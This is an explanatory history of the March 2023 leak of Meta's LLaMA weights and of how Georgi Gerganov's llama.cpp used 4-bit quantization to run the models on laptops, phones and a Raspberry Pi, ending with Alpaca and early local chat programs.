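# llama.cpp's March 2023 release and the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

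## What Meta released in February 2023 and how the weights leaked

LLaMA (short for Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta published the code for running the models but gave their weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights. On 10 March, the software developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a small program that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a MacBook, and within days other people had it working on a Raspberry Pi and a phone. From July 2023, Meta let the public download the weights of its later models, which it spells "Llama".

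### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

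Running a trained model is called inference. The program splits the user's text into tokens, passes them through the weights and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone with the weights file can run, modify and copy the model without the developer's cooperation, and the developer cannot switch it off.

Producing the file accounts for nearly all the expense, since copying it requires only a download. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA*, the paper that accompanied the release, that training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 graphics processors. That comes to roughly a million processor-hours, or some $2 million at the $2 an hour that hobbyists then paid to rent an A100.

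### The models and the terms of access

Meta offered four sizes, 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B, where B stands for billion parameters. All four were base models, which Meta had trained only to continue text, without the further training that teaches a system such as ChatGPT to answer questions and decline some requests.

Meta chose small model sizes to reduce the compute needed to run them. Researchers at DeepMind had earlier studied how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and their recipe would have given a 10B model about 200 billion tokens of text. Touvron and colleagues objected that this ignores inference, which uses compute every time someone runs the model. A smaller model trained for longer than the recipe advises takes more compute to train but less to run. They trained the 7B model on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving at the end. If they had followed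 DeepMind's recipe, the leaked weights would have been much less useful to someone with a laptop.

The paper's best-known result is that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on most benchmarks. LLaMA-13B scored higher on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests that have results for both models. Its largest lead was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 78.1 against 60.5. GPT-3 was slightly ahead on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning (81.0 against 80.1), and on the science questions of OpenBookQA (57.6 against 56.4). On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, LLaMA-13B answered 20.1% correctly without examples, and GPT-3 answered 14.6%.

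The GPT-3 scores came from an earlier OpenAI publication, so the comparison is between two base models and gives little indication of how LLaMA would compare with ChatGPT. The result is also for the 13B model. The 7B model, which was the first to run on a MacBook, trailed GPT-3 on five of the same seven tests, in two cases by less than half a point.

The largest model, 65B, roughly matched the best models of the day, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, but fell a few points behind both on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Touvron and colleagues suspected that the gap came from training on too few books. Their training text included 177 gigabytes of books and papers, while the rival models had used up to two terabytes.

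In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta announced that it would license the weights for noncommercial research and decide case by case whether to grant access to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. It said these conditions were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how many researchers the company had approved and by what criteria.

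Meta's approval process explains a good deal about the leak. According to the setup instructions in Meta's code repository, *LLaMA*, an applicant filled in a Google form. If Meta approved, it emailed the applicant a signed web address, which included a code that Meta's server accepted as proof of permission. The researcher pasted this address into a small download script and ran it. From then on, the script on the researcher's disk contained a working address for downloading the weights.

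### From 4chan to a public mirror

The leak began in a 4chan thread about AI chatbots, where a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which downloaders fetch pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. The torrent is a small description of the files, with a digital fingerprint for each piece so that the receiving computer can check what arrives. As long as some people keep their copies online, the original owner can't stop the sharing by shutting down a single machine.

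Accounts differ on the day the weights were leaked. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday, 2 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gives Friday, 3 March. Time zones do not explain the difference, because 9:45 pm in India is late morning on the same day on the American east coast. The earlier date is more likely because the magazine's account is more specific, giving an hour, a thread and a user name. The link reached a wider public on Friday.

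The torrent link also reached Meta's own repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. A user opened a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files that its owners may accept or ignore. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and proposed adding the torrent link beside Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine read it as a joke mocking the approval process.

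The leaker had also mistakenly left their personal signed address in the download script included in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes on GitHub as shawwn, noticed it. He had earlier assembled Books3, a collection of books that Meta used in training LLaMA. In an interview with The Verge on 6 March, Presser said he started the torrent, learned that it would need more than 16 hours, and found the address while looking through the files that had already arrived. The address still worked and delivered the weights directly from Meta's servers at up to 220 megabytes a second.

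Presser wrote a script that used the address and announced it that weekend. Meta closed the address within about two hours. It was the middle of the night and Presser was at a party, but went down to the basement and copied everything to R2, Cloudflare's storage service. R2 does not charge for outgoing traffic, which mattered because most hosts bill by the gigabyte and each full copy was hundreds of gigabytes. Presser told The Verge that this took 90 minutes. According to time-stamped notes that shawwn posted in *llama-dl* during the night, it took 75 minutes, with the address dead by 2:43 am Chicago time and the mirror ready at 3:58.

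Meta's one quick countermeasure removed the fastest download route for little more than an hour and did not affect the torrent. Presser assumed that thousands of people used the mirror. The announcement had drawn more than 140,000 views by 6 March, but that figure does not show how many people downloaded the weights.

Presser also checked that the files were genuine by pointing a torrent program at the finished download. The program compared the files with the hashes in the torrent and immediately began offering them to others, which it does only when they match. The table lists the parameter counts from the paper beside the file sizes from Presser's notes, so readers can make a second check with arithmetic.

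| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Weight files (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 13.5 |
| 13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 |
| 33B (Meta's files use the label 30B) | 32.5 | 1.4 | 65.1 |
| 65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 130.6 |
| All four | 117.4 | | 235.2 |

Each weight took up two bytes (16 bits), so 117.4 billion weights would take up 234.8 gigabytes. The download was 235,164,838,073 bytes, and the small difference is mostly due to rounding in the parameter counts. A computer has to hold the weights in memory to run the model at a reasonable speed. At two bytes per weight, the 65B model was too big for any single graphics card of the time, and Presser had planned to run it on a cluster of eight A100s. One early user fit it onto a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory by storing each weight in one byte instead of two. llama.cpp also relied on this technique, called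 quantization.

Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant and not a Meta employee, and expected that Meta could identify the person by matching the address in the torrent against the addresses it had sent out. A few days after the post, Analytics India Magazine observed that Meta did not seem to have acted.

### Why the first users were disappointed

Many people who ran LLaMA in the first days thought it was bad. One user asked it about the meaning of life, and Analytics India Magazine printed the reply, which begins with sensible comments on happiness but moves on to "I'm not really a party girl" and more remarks about the speaker's character. Presser was also sceptical at first, and noted that the 30B model did not seem able to identify Captain Picard.

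People had trouble partly because they expected the model to behave like ChatGPT. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, or with unrelated text such as a dating profile. Presser called it a "completion engine" and advised users to write the beginning of the answer they wanted. For example, "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" would work where "What's the theory of relativity?" might not.

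The other part, in Presser's diagnosis, lay in Meta's example code and the way it picked each token. A model's weights yield only probabilities. A separate step, sampling, chooses among them, and its settings can spoil the output of a good model. Presser objected to three of Meta's choices:

- **Temperature.** This setting makes the choice more or less adventurous. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Low values favour the likeliest token. Meta's default was 0.8, and Presser preferred 0.7.
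- **The cut-off.** Meta's code used top-p sampling, which considers the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share. Presser preferred top-k, which considers a fixed number of them.
- **Repetition.** Meta's code had no repetition penalty, a rule that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Without one, Presser found, the model would go on and on about the same thing.

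Presser added the missing pieces one at a time and reported that the model now felt very close to the largest GPT-3. When given a first line in the voice of Data, the android from Star Trek, it wrote a full autobiography of the character and got most of the details right.

The repetition penalty probably made most of the difference. In Presser's experience, top-p is at worst slightly inferior to top-k, and the change in temperature is small. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.8 they become about 65%, 28% and 7%, and at 0.7 about 69%, 26% and 5%. Such differences add up over a long passage, but they hardly explain how the output went from rubbish to Star Trek lore. Another early user, whose comment Presser reposted, also blamed the settings and agreed about the repetition penalty, but got the best results with a fairly high temperature,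 contrary to Presser's advice. None of this was a controlled test, though it fits the paper's benchmark results, many of which did not depend on sampling. On the multiple-choice tests, Touvron and colleagues took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, cited in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported on 8 March that Meta said it would not give up its open research.

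At the same time, Meta began sending takedown notices under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The act lets copyright owners demand that a website remove infringing material, and it protects sites that comply promptly from liability. The first known notice dates from early March. It almost certainly concerned a repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, although Vice reported that the repository was on GitHub. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made the notice public, and its text referred to a "published model". Copies existed on both sites, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

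On 20 March, ten days after the release of llama.cpp, Meta turned to GitHub. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a contractor acting for the company asked GitHub to remove Presser's llama-dl and asserted that most of its forks, the copies under other users' accounts, infringed to the same extent. Under its rule for networks of more than a hundred such copies, GitHub relied on that assertion to take down all 403 repositories. The repositories held Presser's script and notes, while the weights were on Cloudflare's servers and on the computers of everyone who had already downloaded them.

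### Whether copyright covers weights

Meta could enforce its licence against approved researchers, who had accepted the terms, but people who downloaded the torrent had agreed to nothing. Meta had to rely on copyright against them, which applies even without an agreement, but it is not obvious that copyright covers model weights. American copyright protects original works of authorship. Engineers choose the training text and the model's design, but an algorithm computes the weights, and no person chooses their values.

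A draft counter-notice dated 31 March, with blanks for the sender's name and address, sets out the case against Meta. It first argues that most of LLaMA's training data was in the public domain. This is wrong, because it treats publicly available text as if it were free of copyright. About two thirds of the training data came from Common Crawl, an archive of ordinary web pages, many of which are copyrighted. The draft argues more convincingly that weights are the functional product of a mathematical process, and that copyright does not extend to facts and ideas. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns copyright owners that facts, "including data", are generally not copyrightable, though that is general advice and not a judgment about neural networks.

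Presser filed a counter-notice along these lines, and GitHub restored the repository. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report in early 2024, added that Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice, then restores the material unless the owner has gone to court. Meta let that deadline pass, so the restoration does not mean that anyone accepted Presser's argument.

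In Kadrey v. Meta, the best-known litigation over LLaMA, a group of authors sued over the use of their books in training. Willison (2023) quoted Judge Vince Chhabria dismissing as "nonsensical" the theory that the models are themselves adaptations of the plaintiffs' books. In 2025 Chhabria ruled that Meta's training had been fair use. BakerHostetler's *Kadrey v. Meta* attributes the outcome to the authors' failure to present meaningful evidence of harm to the market for their books. Both rulings limit what authors can claim against Meta, but they don't settle whether Meta can claim the weights as a work of its own.

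Meta has continued to treat its model weights as its property. Its Llama 2 licence lists trained weights among Meta's "proprietary" materials, and anyone who accepts the licence is bound by contract whether or not copyright protects the weights. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post, reports that in 2026 a free-software project received a legal notice on Meta's behalf and removed all the models it had derived from Llama. The project did not contest the notice, so the copyright question did not reach a judge in that case either.

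## How llama.cpp ran LLaMA on a MacBook

Gerganov could write llama.cpp in one evening because he had spent much of the previous six months on the parts it needed. Most of those parts came from ggml, his library for neural network arithmetic, and from the programs he had built on it.

### ggml and whisper.cpp

Gerganov is a software developer in Sofia, Bulgaria, with a master's degree in medical physics. In March 2023 he told The Changelog, a programming podcast, that until a few months earlier he had been "a non-AI-believer" who wondered why people put so much effort into neural networks. He began ggml in September 2022 as a hobby project. It is a C library for calculations on tensors, which are vectors, matrices and larger arrays of numbers. Gerganov wanted it to divide work among several processor cores and manage memory strictly, and he took inspiration from LibNC, a similar library by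 Fabrice Bellard.

To try ggml out, Gerganov followed an online tutorial and wrote a program that ran GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. He posted it on Reddit, where it attracted almost no interest. A day or two later, OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. Whisper and GPT-2 are both transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and when Gerganov read OpenAI's code, he thought he had already written about 90% of what he needed to run Whisper. The resulting program, whisper.cpp, loads OpenAI's weights unchanged and does the same calculations as OpenAI's Python program, but in C and C++.

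One of the podcast's hosts transcribed the same episode with both programs on a Mac. OpenAI's took about 20 hours, and whisper.cpp took four or five minutes. The comparison overstates whisper.cpp's advantage, because OpenAI's program by default used a slower search that tracks several candidate transcriptions at once, and the host admitted that it might have been set up wrongly. Gerganov thought some of the gain was real because the Python tools did not yet make full use of Apple's new chips, though he said he was no expert on them.

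He also kept installation short because he thought every extra step "will push people away". Users downloaded the code and typed "make" to install it. The core ggml library is still small. According to Hugging Face's *Introduction to ggml* (2024), it has fewer than five files and compiles to less than one megabyte, while PyTorch, a widely used alternative, usually takes up hundreds of megabytes.

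### The evening of 10 March

When Meta announced LLaMA, Gerganov already had an experimental version of ggml that stored each weight in 4 bits, which he had made for Whisper. He calculated that at this precision even the 65B model would need only about 40 gigabytes of memory, which some MacBooks had. On Friday, 10 March, he came home from work and started writing llama.cpp.

Two days later, in *What is the meaning of hacked?*, the GitHub user effortprogrammer (2023) asked about the project's description, in which Gerganov had written that he "hacked" it in an evening, because the user was worried that someone had broken into it. After another user cleared up the misunderstanding, Gerganov summarized how he had built the program. He began with his ggml example for GPT-J, an earlier open model with a very similar design. LLaMA has a few extra normalization layers, one more matrix in part of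 each layer and a different activation function, and it lacks some terms that GPT-J has. Gerganov found these differences by reading Meta's Python code. He never ran that code, so he could not compare its intermediate results with those of his own program, and he wrote that he had doubts about whether his program was correct.

Gerganov first released llama.cpp at 8:56 pm Sofia time, according to the project's change history (llama.cpp, 2023). In the first README, the project's introductory page, he wrote "I have no idea if it works correctly" (llama.cpp, *Create README.md*). He had tested only the 7B model, whose text started coherently but typically degraded after 30 to 40 tokens. He suspected mistakes in the code that splits text into tokens, and the 4-bit code for Intel-type processors was not ready.

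At 11:46 pm he fixed a bug in the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text. A few minutes later he added a notice to llama.cpp's README telling anyone who saw "garbage results" to update. About an hour after that, the sentence about degrading text was gone. The bug had probably caused the degradation. LLaMA encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that depends on the position, and an error there could easily leave the first few words intact but corrupt later ones.

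The README also contained the log of a sample run. From the prompt "If", the model generated a recommendation of a film for fans of the original Star Wars trilogy and a warning to newcomers that "you will be a little confusing". The random seed in the log, 1678476633, looks like a time in seconds since 1970. If so, Gerganov made the run at 9:30 pm, more than two hours before the fix. The log's memory and speed figures are still useful, because an error in the angles would hardly change either.

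The program came without weights. Users had to obtain Meta's files themselves and put them in a folder, and Gerganov did not link to them. On the podcast, he said he had submitted Meta's application form but did not say whether Meta had approved it. He also said he thought he was in the clear because he was not distributing the model.

By 11:28 the next morning, llama.cpp supported all four sizes. Meta had divided the larger models into two, four or eight files, cutting some matrices by rows and others by columns. Gerganov used references from other users to work out how to join the pieces.

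### From Meta's files to text

Running the 7B model took four steps, of which the user had to do the first two only once:

1. A Python script read Meta's file and wrote the weights out again in ggml's format, at 16 bits each, together with the model's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.
2. A second program quantized this file, storing nearly all the weights in 4 bits.
3. The main program loaded the quantized file into memory, which took 1.3 seconds in Gerganov's log.
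4. It then generated text one token at a time on the computer's ordinary processor, the CPU, without using the graphics processor.

In the last step, the program looks up the current token's vector of 4,096 numbers in a table. The vector passes through 32 layers. Each layer first brings in information from earlier tokens, which is called attention, and then transforms the vector further. Almost all of this work is multiplying a matrix of weights by a vector. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the program uses them to sample the next token.

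Gerganov's sample run used a temperature of 0.8 and both top-k and top-p cut-offs. The first version had no repetition penalty, a feature Presser had also found missing from Meta's code. A contributor added one on 12 March.

### Rounding weights to 4 bits

A 16-bit number can have 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16. The weights of a model are mostly small fractions, so llama.cpp could not simply round them to whole numbers. It divided each row of a matrix into blocks of 32 weights and gave every block its own scale. The code in llama.cpp's *Support all LLaMA models + change Q4_0 quantization storage* shows the calculation:

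- The scale *d* is the largest magnitude in the block, divided by 7.
- The program divides each weight by *d* and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives a result from −7 to 7.
- It adds 8, so that the result is never negative, and packs two of these 4-bit numbers into each byte.
- To recover a weight *w* from a stored number *q*, it calculates *w* = *d* × (*q* − 8).

Suppose the largest magnitude in a block is 0.070. The scale is then 0.010, and five of the block's weights might come out as follows:

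| Original weight | Divided by scale | Rounded | Stored | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.070 | −7.0 | −7 | 1 | −0.070 | 0 |
| −0.018 | −1.8 | −2 | 6 | −0.020 | 0.002 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 0.031 | 3.1 | 3 | 11 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| 0.046 | 4.6 | 5 | 13 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

The error is at most half the scale, or a fourteenth of the largest weight in the block, so one large weight can make the others much less accurate. If the same block also contained a weight of 0.70, the scale would be 0.10 and four of the five weights above would become zero. The blocks are small to limit this effect. An outlier in a block of 32 affects only the other 31 weights, whereas it would affect millions if the whole matrix shared one scale.

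The first version stored results from −7 to 7 as 1 to 15, leaving 0 unused among its 16 possible values. A later change, llama.cpp's *ggml : use full range for Q4_0 and Q4_2 quantization*, used the remaining value by mapping the weight of largest magnitude to −8. Existing files continued to work.

Gerganov stored each block's scale as a 32-bit number, so a block of 32 four-bit weights needs 32 × 4 + 32 = 160 bits, or 5 bits per weight. This shrinks the 7B model's 6.74 billion weights from 13.5 gigabytes to 4.21. The program logged this size as 4,017.27 MB because it counted 1,048,576 bytes to the megabyte.

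The match is exact. Based on the dimensions in the log, the model's matrices contain 6,738,149,376 weights, which take up 4,211,343,360 bytes at 5 bits each. The conversion script kept the normalization layers' 266,240 weights at 32 bits, which adds 1,064,960 bytes. The total is 4,212,408,320 bytes, or 4,017.27 megabytes as the program counts them. The same arithmetic gives 40.8 gigabytes for the 65B model, in line with Gerganov's estimate of about 40.

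### What the rounding cost in accuracy

Researchers had shown in the preceding months that large language models could work well with 4 bits per weight. *GPTQ* (Frantar et al., 2022) reduced models with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per weight with negligible loss of accuracy, in about four hours on one GPU. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) argued that 4 bits is usually the best choice for a given amount of memory, because a larger model at 4 bits tends to outperform a smaller one at higher precision. It also found that quantizing in small blocks helps.

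llama.cpp used small blocks but a much simpler method than GPTQ. It rounded every weight on its own, without regard to what the weight does in the model. GPTQ runs sample text through the model to estimate how much an error in each weight would disturb a layer's output. As it rounds some weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. This takes more computation and more complicated code.

Gerganov wrote in the README that he did not know how his rounding had affected the model. The next day MarkSchmidty (2023), in *GPTQ Quantization (3-bit and 4-bit)*, asked for benchmarks and proposed switching to GPTQ. Gerganov was willing to try it if someone could show him a simple routine, but another contributor looked at the algorithm and found it "a little hairy", and it used linear algebra that ggml did not have.

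A third participant, Ayushk4, had tested both methods and reported mixed results. GPTQ did worse than plain rounding on the 7B model in the format llama.cpp used, but better in the other cases, which included the 13B model and a format that stores an offset as well as a scale for each block. Ayushk4 also found that the 13B model at 3 bits beat the 7B model at 16 bits, although its weights take up only about 5 gigabytes, compared with 13.5. The tests used small samples from two standard text collections, so they are weak evidence on the exact ranking, but they suggest that Gerganov lost little by choosing plain rounding for the one model he ran that evening.

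In May, Gerganov wrote in the same discussion that quality seemed to depend mainly on how much data a format keeps, and much less on how it represents that data. By then llama.cpp also offered 5-bit and 8-bit formats for users with memory to spare.

### Why memory limits the speed

Besides the weights, the program keeps a cache of data about earlier tokens in memory, because attention uses them to process each new token and recalculating the data every time would be slow. For each token, the cache holds two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of the 32 layers. At four bytes per number, that is one megabyte per token, and Gerganov's version allowed for 512 tokens. In the log, this cache takes up 512 MB of a total of about 4,529 MB. That total fits on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, while the 16-bit weights alone would not have fit.

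Quantization also made the program faster. The processor uses practically every weight in the model to produce each token, and its caches are far too small to hold 4 gigabytes, so it must read the weights from main memory again every time. In Gerganov's log, each token took 54.53 milliseconds, a rate of about 18 tokens a second. Reading 4.21 gigabytes in that time means a read speed of about 77 gigabytes a second. At that speed, the 16-bit model would have produced fewer than six tokens a second, and the 4-bit 65B model about two.

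After loading a weight, the processor only multiplies it by one number from the input vector and adds the result to a running total. llama.cpp did this with Neon, a set of instructions on Apple's chips that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. One Neon instruction loads 16 bytes, which hold the 32 values of one block. llama.cpp had already rounded the vector to 4 bits in the same way as the weights, so it could multiply a block of weights by a block of the vector as small whole numbers and apply both blocks' scales at the end.

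For large matrix multiplications, Gerganov also used Accelerate, Apple's library for fast math. He believed it ran on a special coprocessor but had not looked into it: "I don't really care, it's just fast." Accelerate had made a big difference in whisper.cpp, which processes a long stretch of audio at once. It helps much less when a program generates one token at a time, so Neon probably handled most of the computation in llama.cpp.

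The dependence on memory explains how a laptop could come anywhere near the speed of a data-centre processor. In a comparison quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in August 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that Nvidia's A100 does about 200 times as many calculations a second as a MacBook's M2 chip, but reads memory only about 20 times as fast (1,935 gigabytes a second against 100). For one user generating one stream of text, the M2 should therefore be only about 20 times slower. The factor of 200 is rough, since it compares the A100's speed at 4-bit arithmetic with the M2's at higher precision, but the conclusion depends on the memory figures.

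The A100 uses its speed better when it processes many tokens together, because it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. A company serving many customers can combine their requests to do this. Prompts can also be processed this way because all their tokens are known in advance, and llama.cpp processed them eight tokens at a time by default. Citing tests by EXO, which works on running models on local hardware, Willison wrote in 2025 that arithmetic speed limits prompt processing, while memory speed limits generating the answer.

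Gerganov's log does not identify his Mac, but its memory must have been faster than the basic M1's. The log implies a read speed of 77 gigabytes a second, and the basic M1 reads 68.25, according to *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?*, an essay from August 2023. If the Mac's memory was much faster, unpacking and multiplying the 4-bit numbers may also have limited the program's speed, and better code could then have made it faster on the same laptop.

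## The spread to other laptops, the Raspberry Pi and phones

Other people had llama.cpp working within hours. Simon Willison started writing up a first run at 8:19 pm California time on 10 March, a little over nine hours after Gerganov published the program. By 14 March, people had also run it on a Raspberry Pi and two phone models, though some of these took many minutes to write a paragraph.

### The first four days

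Willison used a MacBook Pro with Apple's M2 chip and 64 gigabytes of memory, far more than the 7B model needed. The notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, include the prompt "The first man on the moon was" and the resulting paragraph about Apollo 11, which gave Neil Armstrong's age, his middle initial and the landing date correctly. Willison ran 13B the next morning, once llama.cpp supported it. Willison (2023) wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that running such models on a laptop had become possible a few years earlier than expected.

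Willison reported that the 7B model took a few seconds to finish, but he did not publish an exact speed. *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?* gives about 16 tokens a second for 7B on an M2 MacBook Pro. At that rate, the 128 tokens that Willison allowed would take about 8 seconds. The 13B model has about twice as many weights to read, so it probably took about twice as long.

On Sunday, 12 March, Artem Andreenko announced that the 7B model ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, with 4 gigabytes of memory. Willison (2023) quoted Andreenko as saying it was "super slow", at about 10 seconds per token. A day later, Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, put the announcement on Saturday, but the random seed in Andreenko's log, read as a time, falls on Sunday evening in Europe.

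Anish Thite ran the 7B model on a Google Pixel 6 phone on Monday, at 26 seconds per token. On Tuesday, Willison added that the older Pixel 5 had reached one second per token.

| Date in March 2023 | Device (all running 7B) | Time per token | Time for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gerganov's MacBook | 54.53 milliseconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 10 | M2 MacBook Pro, Willison's type of laptop | about 63 milliseconds | 6 seconds |
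| 12 | Raspberry Pi 4, 4 GB | about 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 13 | Pixel 6 | 26 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 14 | Pixel 5 | about 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds |

A hundred tokens is about 75 English words, and the times exclude loading the model and reading the prompt. Both phones came with 8 gigabytes of memory, so memory size does not explain why the older one was 26 times faster. The difference more likely came from how people compiled or configured the program, and Thite's figure is a poor guide to what a Pixel 6 could do.

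### Why the Raspberry Pi was so slow

Andreenko posted a log in *Raspberry Pi 4 4GB*, a discussion on llama.cpp's GitHub page. The loaded model needed 4,529 MB of memory, as on Gerganov's MacBook, but the Pi had only 3,792 MB, too little even for the weights. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system moves some data to disk or a memory card and fetches it back when a program needs it, which is called swapping. Andreenko's Pi had 5.2 GB of data swapped out.

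Swapping works badly for language models. The program reads all the weights in the same order for every token, so by the time it returns to the first layers, the system may well have moved them out to make room for the last ones. The system can then have to fetch much more than the few hundred megabytes that did not fit in memory.

Andreenko also blamed swapping. The best evidence for this is that another participant, Ronsor, got about one token a second, ten times as fast, on a Pi 4 with 8 gigabytes of memory. The two versions of the board have the same processor. Ronsor first had to restore some older code, because the Pi's processor lacked an instruction that llama.cpp had begun to use. Nobody ran the same build on both boards, so it is still an inference that swapping accounts for most of the difference.

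On 22 March, the hobbyist site Hackaday gave a rule of thumb that anything with more than 4 gigabytes of memory could run LLaMA. That is about right for the 7B model, but the rule doesn't cover speed, and one reader commented that the Pi and phones were still quite slow.

### Getting answers from a base model

Even on a fast laptop, users had to write prompts that suited a base model. In Willison's first attempts, "Step by step guide to raise the dead:" produced something like a library catalogue entry for a Spanish book on witchcraft. A prompt that asked for Python code in English and then began the code did not work, but when he gave the model only the first line of a function, it wrote a usable one.

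The 7B model listed pairs of other animals, such as "The Goat and the Giraffe Café", when asked for punning names for a coffee shop run by otters. The 13B model did a little better when the prompt was about beavers, but then got stuck repeating the word "Beaver". Willison had not yet found a prompt that made LLaMA summarize a text, which ChatGPT did on request.

### Alpaca

A group at Stanford University showed on 13 March that instruction tuning could fix much of this for less than $600. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how they turned LLaMA 7B into a model that follows instructions.

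Taori and colleagues needed thousands of examples of instructions with good answers. Paying people to write them would have been expensive, so they used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions and that anyone could use for a fee. They started with 175 examples that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. One was to explain the idiom "black sheep". Willison explained from the published code that each request asked the model for a list of 20 varied tasks with answers and supplied three of the 175 as the first items for it to continue from.

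This produced 52,000 examples for under $500. Taori and colleagues then spent less than $100 training LLaMA 7B on them for three hours on eight A100 processors. The cost was low because Meta had already trained the base model and OpenAI had already built the model that supplied the answers.

Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 on everyday tasks, such as writing emails and social media posts, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would typically shift the result by six or seven wins in either direction, so a sample this small could easily have missed a modest advantage for one of them. The test also covered only single requests, and it compared Alpaca with the model whose answers it was trained to imitate.

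Although evaluators preferred Alpaca and text-davinci-003 about equally, Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma. Willison pointed out that the comparison had probably used 16-bit weights, so it did not establish how good a 4-bit Alpaca on a laptop would be.

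Stanford published the examples and the training recipe but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence barred commercial use, OpenAI's terms barred using its output to develop competing models, and the group had not designed adequate safety measures. Stanford also ran a public demo with a filter for harmful content, but later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies.

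Taori and colleagues had acknowledged that people could get around such safeguards by training their own version, and others did so within days. Replicate, a company that runs AI models for customers, trained a copy and published instructions. *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine*, by Willison, summarized the process as taking a few hours on one or more rented A100s. Another reproduction, alpaca-lora, used a cheaper method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Holding back the weights therefore delayed public access to an Alpaca-like model by a few days at most. A LessWrong discussion, also called *Alpaca*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thought people had not realized "what a big deal it is" that such cheap training on another model's output worked.

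### The first chat programs

Even before Alpaca, a developer known as cocktailpeanut had made installation easier with *Dalai* (cocktailpeanut, 2023), released on 12 March. It took two commands, one to install the 7B model and one to open it in a web browser. Dalai ran on llama.cpp and downloaded the weights through Presser's project, llama-dl, so users did not need to apply to Meta or find the torrent. At first it offered only the base model, which needed careful prompting to answer questions. cocktailpeanut added Alpaca on 16 March.

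The same day, the developer antimatter15 created alpaca.cpp, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The project combined LLaMA, an open reproduction of Alpaca and a modified version of llama.cpp with a chat interface, according to its description, *Alpaca.cpp*. Mac and Windows users could download a ready-made program, and a demonstration showed it running on an M2 MacBook Air using 4 gigabytes of weights. Less than a week after llama.cpp's release, people could type a question to a model on their own laptop and get an answer without having to write the start of the answer themselves.

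Gerganov took a different approach in a voice assistant that he demonstrated in late March. whisper.cpp turned the user's speech into text, LLaMA wrote a reply, and Apple's Siri voice read it out (Willison, 2023). The Decoder's *Thanks to AI, you can now Whisper to an LLaMA* describes the prompt, which included an instruction to act as a "helpful, friendly, and honest" assistant. If the text so far looks like a conversation with a good assistant, the most likely continuation is another good reply.

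Willison (2023) considered GPT4All the easiest option by 29 March. Its developers had trained LLaMA on about 800,000 examples from a newer OpenAI model, roughly 15 times as many as Alpaca used. They provided programs for Windows, Linux and both types of Mac, and linked directly to a 3.9-gigabyte file of 4-bit weights.

### Mapping the weights into memory

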